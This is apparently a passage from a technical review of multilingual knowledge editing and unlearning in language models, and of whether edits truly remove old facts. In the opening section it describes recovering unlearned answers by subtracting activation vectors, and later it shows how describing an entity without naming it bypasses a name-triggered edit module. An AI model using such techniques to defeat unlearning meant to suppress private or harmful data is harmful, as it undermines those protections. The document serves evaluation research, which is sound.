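The researchers started with a model that had not unlearned any of the authors and made a copy of it unlearn a different set of authors. They compared the two models' internal activity on the same English questions to get a vector for each layer that represents the general effect of unlearning. They then subtracted these vectors from the original unlearned model's activity while it answered questions about the authors it was meant to unlearn.

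The vectors restored about half of the lost score in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. They also restored some answers in the other languages, especially Chinese, although they came only from English questions. Random vectors of the same size had a much weaker effect. Since the English vectors came from questions about other authors, they are unlikely to have contained the missing answers, so those answers must still have been in the models' weights.

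The team found the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO, which don't teach the model to refuse. This makes it less likely that the vectors only switched off a habit of refusing, which the original method could have created by training the model to say "I don't know". The amount recovered is a best case, because the team used the forgotten facts to choose the strength of the change. An outsider would also need access to the model's internal activity and, to compute the vectors this way, a copy of the model from before unlearning.

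The results resemble those from reversing edits, where removing part of the edited weights often restored the original answer. They also suggest that forgetting can spread between languages without removing the fact, if it spreads through a signal that suppresses the answer.

### How far the comparison with editing holds

Script seems to matter for both editing and unlearning. English edits transfer best to other European languages, most of which use the Latin alphabet. Unlearning in English affected facts taught in Turkish, which also uses the Latin alphabet, far more than facts taught in Russian, even though Russian is related to English and Turkish isn't. Hindi written in Latin letters also passed the TOFU test on Llama 3 and Aya 23, where Hindi in its usual script failed, though the remaining gaps differed by only about two points.

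Korean is an exception to this pattern. It has a different script from English and belongs to a different language family, yet unlearning in English with GradDiff cut the probability of the right answers in Korean from 0.93 to 0.30. Unlearning in Korean had an equally strong effect on English. Unlearning can evidently transfer between languages with different scripts, at least for facts taught in both languages.

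Unlearning and editing both often transfer unevenly between languages, but not in a consistent direction. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning in English usually affected other languages more than unlearning in those languages affected English. Ifergan and colleagues found that edits transferred better from French to English than from English to French. Farashah and colleagues found that the direction could depend on the method. GradDiff left the probability at 0.45 in both directions between English and Russian, whereas GradDiff-KL left it at 0.35 from English to Russian and 0.19 from Russian to English.

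The choice of method seems to matter more for forgetting than for editing. The editing methods FT-M and ROME differed modestly once their edits worked equally well in English, while the unlearning methods GradDiff and NPO differed greatly in French. This may be because unlearning methods vary more in how much they disturb the rest of the model.

An edit made in English has to make the model produce a particular new answer in Hindi, often in different tokens. Unlearning only has to stop the model from producing the old answer, and almost any disruption can do that. We should therefore expect forgetting to spread further across languages than edits, even if both act on the same stored fact, so a 50% rate of forgetting in Hindi isn't equivalent to a 50% rate of successful edits.

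Unlearning that trains a model to say "I don't know" or "Unknown" uses the same target answer for every question. The model can learn this answer as a general response, which should carry over to another language more easily than a specific claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

General damage doesn't explain all of the spread, though. Farashah and colleagues also tested each language on the authors the model was supposed to remember, and the results suggest that much of the transfer was specific to the forgotten authors. After unlearning in English with GradDiff, the probability of the right answers in French fell from 0.96 to 0.24 for the forgotten authors, but only from 0.97 to 0.87 for the others.

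## If an edit works in every language, has the old fact been removed?

An edit can work in every language without removing the old fact. Some of the methods that reach the most languages leave the model's weights unchanged, so the old fact is still there even when the edit succeeds. Other methods change the weights, but their formulas keep the model as close as possible to the original wherever the edit doesn't apply, which can include questions in any language the editor left out.

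### Putting the new fact in the prompt

In-context editing (IKE) puts the new fact in the prompt, and the user's question can be in another language. Wang and colleagues compared IKE with ROME on Bi-ZsRE. The table shows exact-match scores, in per cent, for English edits to Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B.

| Method | English rewording | Chinese rewording | English question with a further step | Unrelated Chinese answers unchanged |
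|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 87.85 | 6.75 | 0.00 | 67.60 |
| IKE | 98.36 | 69.72 | 17.84 | 6.75 |

IKE adds text to the prompt without changing the model, so the model gives its old answer again when that text is removed. Yet IKE carried the new fact into Chinese ten times as often as ROME. It also did better on questions that need a further reasoning step, which people might take as a sign of a deeper edit.

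IKE's weakness is that it changed about 93% of the Chinese answers to unrelated questions. Some of these answers may have changed only in wording, because extra text in a prompt affects how a model phrases its answers.

Nie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *BMIKE-53*, tested English in-context edits in 52 other languages. GPT-4o translated facts from ZsRE, CounterFact and WikiFactDiff, a collection of real changes recorded in Wikidata. These are the average F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B across the 52 languages, with eight worked examples in the prompt:

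| Facts | Editing prompt, translated | Rewording | Further step | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 74.86 | 74.79 | 32.86 | 16.15 |
| CounterFact | 73.88 | 73.19 | 41.17 | 47.55 |
| WikiFactDiff | 71.98 | 71.34 | 14.58 | 13.84 |

F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, but this probably matters less for CounterFact, where the English answers are single words. Scores were lower for languages with non-Latin scripts, whatever their language family. One reason is that the model sometimes gave the right answer in English, which counts as a failure even though the edit had taken effect.

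The worked examples always matched the type of question in the test, which nobody could arrange without knowing the question in advance. With a mixture of types, the CounterFact score on unrelated questions fell from 47.55 to 11.40, while the score on translated editing prompts rose slightly, to 75.15. Wide transfer therefore doesn't depend on matched examples, but protecting other answers does. (The scores for unrelated questions are also low because they count correct answers, and the model may not have known some of these facts before the edit.)

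*CLICKER* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) largely solved this problem by adding a fact to the prompt only when it seems relevant. The system keeps the edits in a separate list. A trained text encoder finds the edit closest to the user's question, and the system uses that edit only if the match is close enough. Finally, the system asks the model to put its answer in the language of the question.

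They tested the system on GPT-4o-mini, whose weights they couldn't access. English edits produced exactly the right answer to 94.50% of editing prompts translated into German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Plain IKE scored only 21.50% on the translated prompts, so the result depends heavily on how the system builds the prompt. The unrelated questions were harder than usual because they shared the edit's relation. For example, after an edit to the official language of the United Nations, the model might be asked for the official language of South Africa. The system still scored 99.33% on these questions.

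This edit leaves the old fact intact, even though it is close to perfect by the usual measures. It works in every tested language and doesn't change other answers, but anyone who asks GPT-4o-mini the same question outside the system gets the original model's answer.

### Does X-KDE need the edit in the prompt?

Wu and colleagues' method, X-KDE, looks at first like a counterexample. It trains the model's weights, and its edits transfer better than with any other method they tested. They describe the goal as getting models to "internalize" the edited knowledge.

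However, the training teaches a general skill. In the first stage, each example gives the model an edit in one language and a question in the same language or another, and the model learns to answer in the language of the question. A second stage trains it to prefer answers in the right language over common mistakes, such as replying in the language of the edit. Changing a fact later still requires putting the new fact in the prompt. Wu and colleagues say that the first stage works through in-context learning, and they class X-KDE with methods that store edits outside the model and retrieve them.

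X-KDE's training data are only in English and Chinese, but the skill carries over to very different languages. English edits to Llama 2 7B had F1 scores of 87.43 in German, 91.23 in Turkish and 89.66 in Thai. In Thai, IKE scored 54.38, while ROME and FT-M scored about 36 and their edits had no visible effect. The model can therefore give many of the new answers in Thai when the new fact is in the prompt, so an inability to give those answers in Thai doesn't explain why the weight edits failed there.

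X-KDE's training probably leaves most old facts in place. It includes questions outside the scope of an edit, which teach the model to keep its usual answers. The trained model also scored 29.36 in English on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, compared with 19.39 for the original model.

### A module that switches on at a name

BabelReFT, the method that Green and colleagues introduced with BabelEdits, also keeps the original weights. It adds a small module for each edited subject and a list of that subject's names in all the chosen languages. When one of those names appears in a question, the module changes the model's internal vectors at the tokens of the name. If h is one of these vectors, the module replaces it with

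h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h)

The matrix W₂ reads a few numbers from h, and W₁h + b computes what those numbers should be after the edit. W₂ᵀ then writes the difference back into h. Training sets W₁, W₂ and b so that the model gives the new answer to the editing prompt.

After 1,042 English edits to Llama 3.1 8B, BabelReFT's average reliability over 11 languages was 36.51, nearly twice FT-M's. With BabelReFT, the model's XQuAD score was almost unchanged at 29.18, whereas FT-M reduced it to nearly zero.

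Green and colleagues also tried a version that switched on only for names in the editing language. Its average reliability was slightly lower, at 32.13, probably because many names have the same spelling in several languages. The score fell more, from 27.85 to 11.96, on questions that used another name for the subject.

The list of names is also the method's weak point for hiding a fact, because a question can describe the subject without naming it. Suppose the list contains "Eiffel Tower" and its translations, and someone asks in which city Gustave Eiffel's company built a 300-metre iron tower for the 1889 World's Fair. If no name on the list appears in the question, the module stays off and the original model answers.

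An edit may fail in a language even when the list covers it. Reliability was 98.49 in English, 64.38 in Italian and 49.86 in French, but 19.44 in Japanese and 2.17 in Burmese. The list includes Japanese and Burmese names, so the module should usually have switched on. A signal trained on English answer tokens may do little for answers in another script. That may also be why Verma and colleagues' English edits had no effect on average in Hindi, even after they aligned the keys. Llama's weak Burmese could also explain the low Burmese score.

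### Editing in several languages together

Another approach is to edit the weights in every language that matters. Hu and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 1,000 facts from CLM-Bench in Chinese and English together. The table shows reliability in per cent.

| Model | Test language | Edited in that language only | Edited in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Chinese | 63.21 | 63.21 |
| Llama3-8B | English | 75.47 | 72.73 |
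| Qwen2-7B | Chinese | 67.56 | 63.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | English | 80.69 | 82.13 |
| Mistral-7B | Chinese | 6.99 | 6.73 |
| Mistral-7B | English | 57.74 | 55.39 |

Editing in both languages gave each language roughly the same result as editing it separately, even when that result was bad. Mistral scored 33.85 in Chinese after English edits alone, but adding the Chinese edits lowered the score to 6.73. The joint edit looks like two separate edits, and nothing suggests that it replaced a single shared fact.

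*Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* takes this to 12 languages, with 700 facts in each. The study computes a separate MEMIT update for every language and then combines them. For language j, with keys Kⱼ and residuals Rⱼ, MEMIT's formula contains the product KⱼKⱼᵀ. The most reliable way to combine the updates was to replace this product with a matrix S, the sum of the products for all 12 languages, before adding the updates together. The total is then

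ΔW = (R₁K₁ᵀ + … + R₁₂K₁₂ᵀ)(C + S)⁻¹

In any one layer, this is just MEMIT's ordinary formula for a single batch containing every fact in all 12 languages. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the languages and over four measures (editing prompts, rewordings, unrelated questions and questions with a further step):

| Update | Average score |
|---|---|
| One language only | 63.85 |
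| Sum, with S shared | 59.62 |
| Sum with S shared, divided by 12 | 39.22 |
| Plain sum of separate updates | 0.00 |

The update divided by 12 is so small that its score of 39.22 is probably close to an unedited model's. Measured from that score, editing in all 12 languages together keeps about four fifths of the gain from editing in one. The plain sum fails completely, so updates for different languages must interfere with one another. But 12 large batches of unrelated English facts might interfere in the same way, so this doesn't show that the languages share facts.

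Neither study measured whether the old answers survived. The formulas give little reason to think they were removed, because they specify new values only for the listed keys and minimize changes everywhere else. If the model can also retrieve "Paris" through an unlisted key, such as the tower's name in a thirteenth language, the method is designed to preserve that association.

### Languages left out of the edit

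LangEdit, the method in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, makes this preservation explicit. It edits a model in successive batches, each in one language, and restricts each new update so that it doesn't disturb the earlier ones. If K_old contains the keys of the earlier edits, the new change ΔW has to satisfy, at least approximately,

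ΔW K_old = 0

The edited layer then returns the same values for those keys as before, so a Chinese edit can't undo an earlier English one. Like AlphaEdit, LangEdit also protects a sample of Wikipedia facts from the start.

After 2,400 edits in six languages with LangEdit, Llama 3 8B scored 82.54% on the editing prompts, compared with 80.34% with AlphaEdit and 31.15% before editing. That advantage over AlphaEdit is small, but LangEdit better preserved the model's general abilities. The model's average score on four multilingual tasks was 66.24 with LangEdit, 60.59 with AlphaEdit and 69.3 before editing.

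The study also tested questions in languages that weren't used for the edits:

| Test language | Unedited model | After LangEdit |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.03 | 59.02 |
| German | 30.15 | 58.12 |
| Dutch | 30.62 | 56.33 |
| French | 31.51 | 56.41 |
| Spanish | 31.71 | 55.89 |

These results are easier to interpret than most because they include scores from before editing. Editing in the test language raised the average score by about 51 points, and leaving that language out of the edits still raised it by 24 to 28 points, about half as much. But it's unclear from the study which language the edits were in for each row. All five test languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, and other methods also transfer well among such languages. Chinese, one of the six editing languages, was not included in this test.

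The edit partly carries over to similar languages, but nobody has shown how far it carries over to others. The evidence on unlearning is also incomplete. Removing facts in several languages often helped remove them in a language that was left out, but Lu and Koehn found that unlearning in 20 languages could also make false answers more common elsewhere.

### What success in every language can show

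If a fact has been removed, the model should give the old answer no more often than chance in any language. A single language in which it still reliably gives the old answer is enough to show that the fact wasn't removed. Removal doesn't require the model to give the new answer in any language.

An edit that works in every language hasn't necessarily removed the old fact. IKE, CLICKER and BabelReFT all spread new answers to other languages without changing any of the model's original weights, so the old fact can remain fully intact. A test that only checks for the new answer can't show whether the old fact is still there.

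Methods that change the weights might remove the old fact, but a successful edit is weak evidence that they have. Hase and colleagues found that edits can work at layers with little sign of the original fact, which suggests that a strong new signal can override an old one. If someone edits a fact in 12 languages and the edit works in all 12, 12 separate overrides would produce the same result. Success in a language left out of the edit is somewhat stronger evidence of removal, although the edit may have changed only a shared part of the computation that produces the answer.

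For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the old fact has been removed. A company that only wants its chatbot to stop giving an outdated answer can keep the correction in the prompt and control what users see. But it can't then claim to have deleted the old fact, and anyone who obtains the weights can query the model without the correction.

### What a claim of removal should test

The first step is to switch off everything the edit added. For IKE, CLICKER and X-KDE, that means removing the new fact from the prompt, and for BabelReFT it means disabling the modules. If the old answer returns, the method was suppressing the old fact, and no further test is needed.

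When an edit changes the weights, testers should compare the model's answers before and after the edit in each language. They should include languages left out of the edit, especially those written in other scripts, and questions that are reworded, use alternative names for the subject, or describe it without naming it. Sampling several answers to each question would also catch an old answer that is now the second most likely. None of the questions should mention the old answer.

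A clean result is weaker evidence of removal when the test has fewer questions. If a test recovers none of 200 deleted facts in a given language, up to about 1.5% of such facts could still be recoverable by that test, at 95% confidence (the value of p for which (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05). Private data would need a larger test.

Asking a model questions isn't enough to show that a fact has been removed. Testers with access to the model should also look for the old answer in its middle layers, as Patil and colleagues did, and try to reverse the edit without using the original weights, as Youssef and colleagues did. They could also subtract the general effect of unlearning from the model's internal activity, as Xiang and colleagues did to restore many answers. None of these tests can replace the others, since a deletion that passes one may fail another.

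Another test is to train the edited model briefly on data that doesn't reveal the old fact and see whether the fact returns. It also helps to give the same training to a model that never learned the fact, because answers that appear in both models could come from guessing or from the new data. This comparison is easy with the invented authors in TOFU. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, it would mean training a new model without any text that reveals the answer, which is hardly possible.
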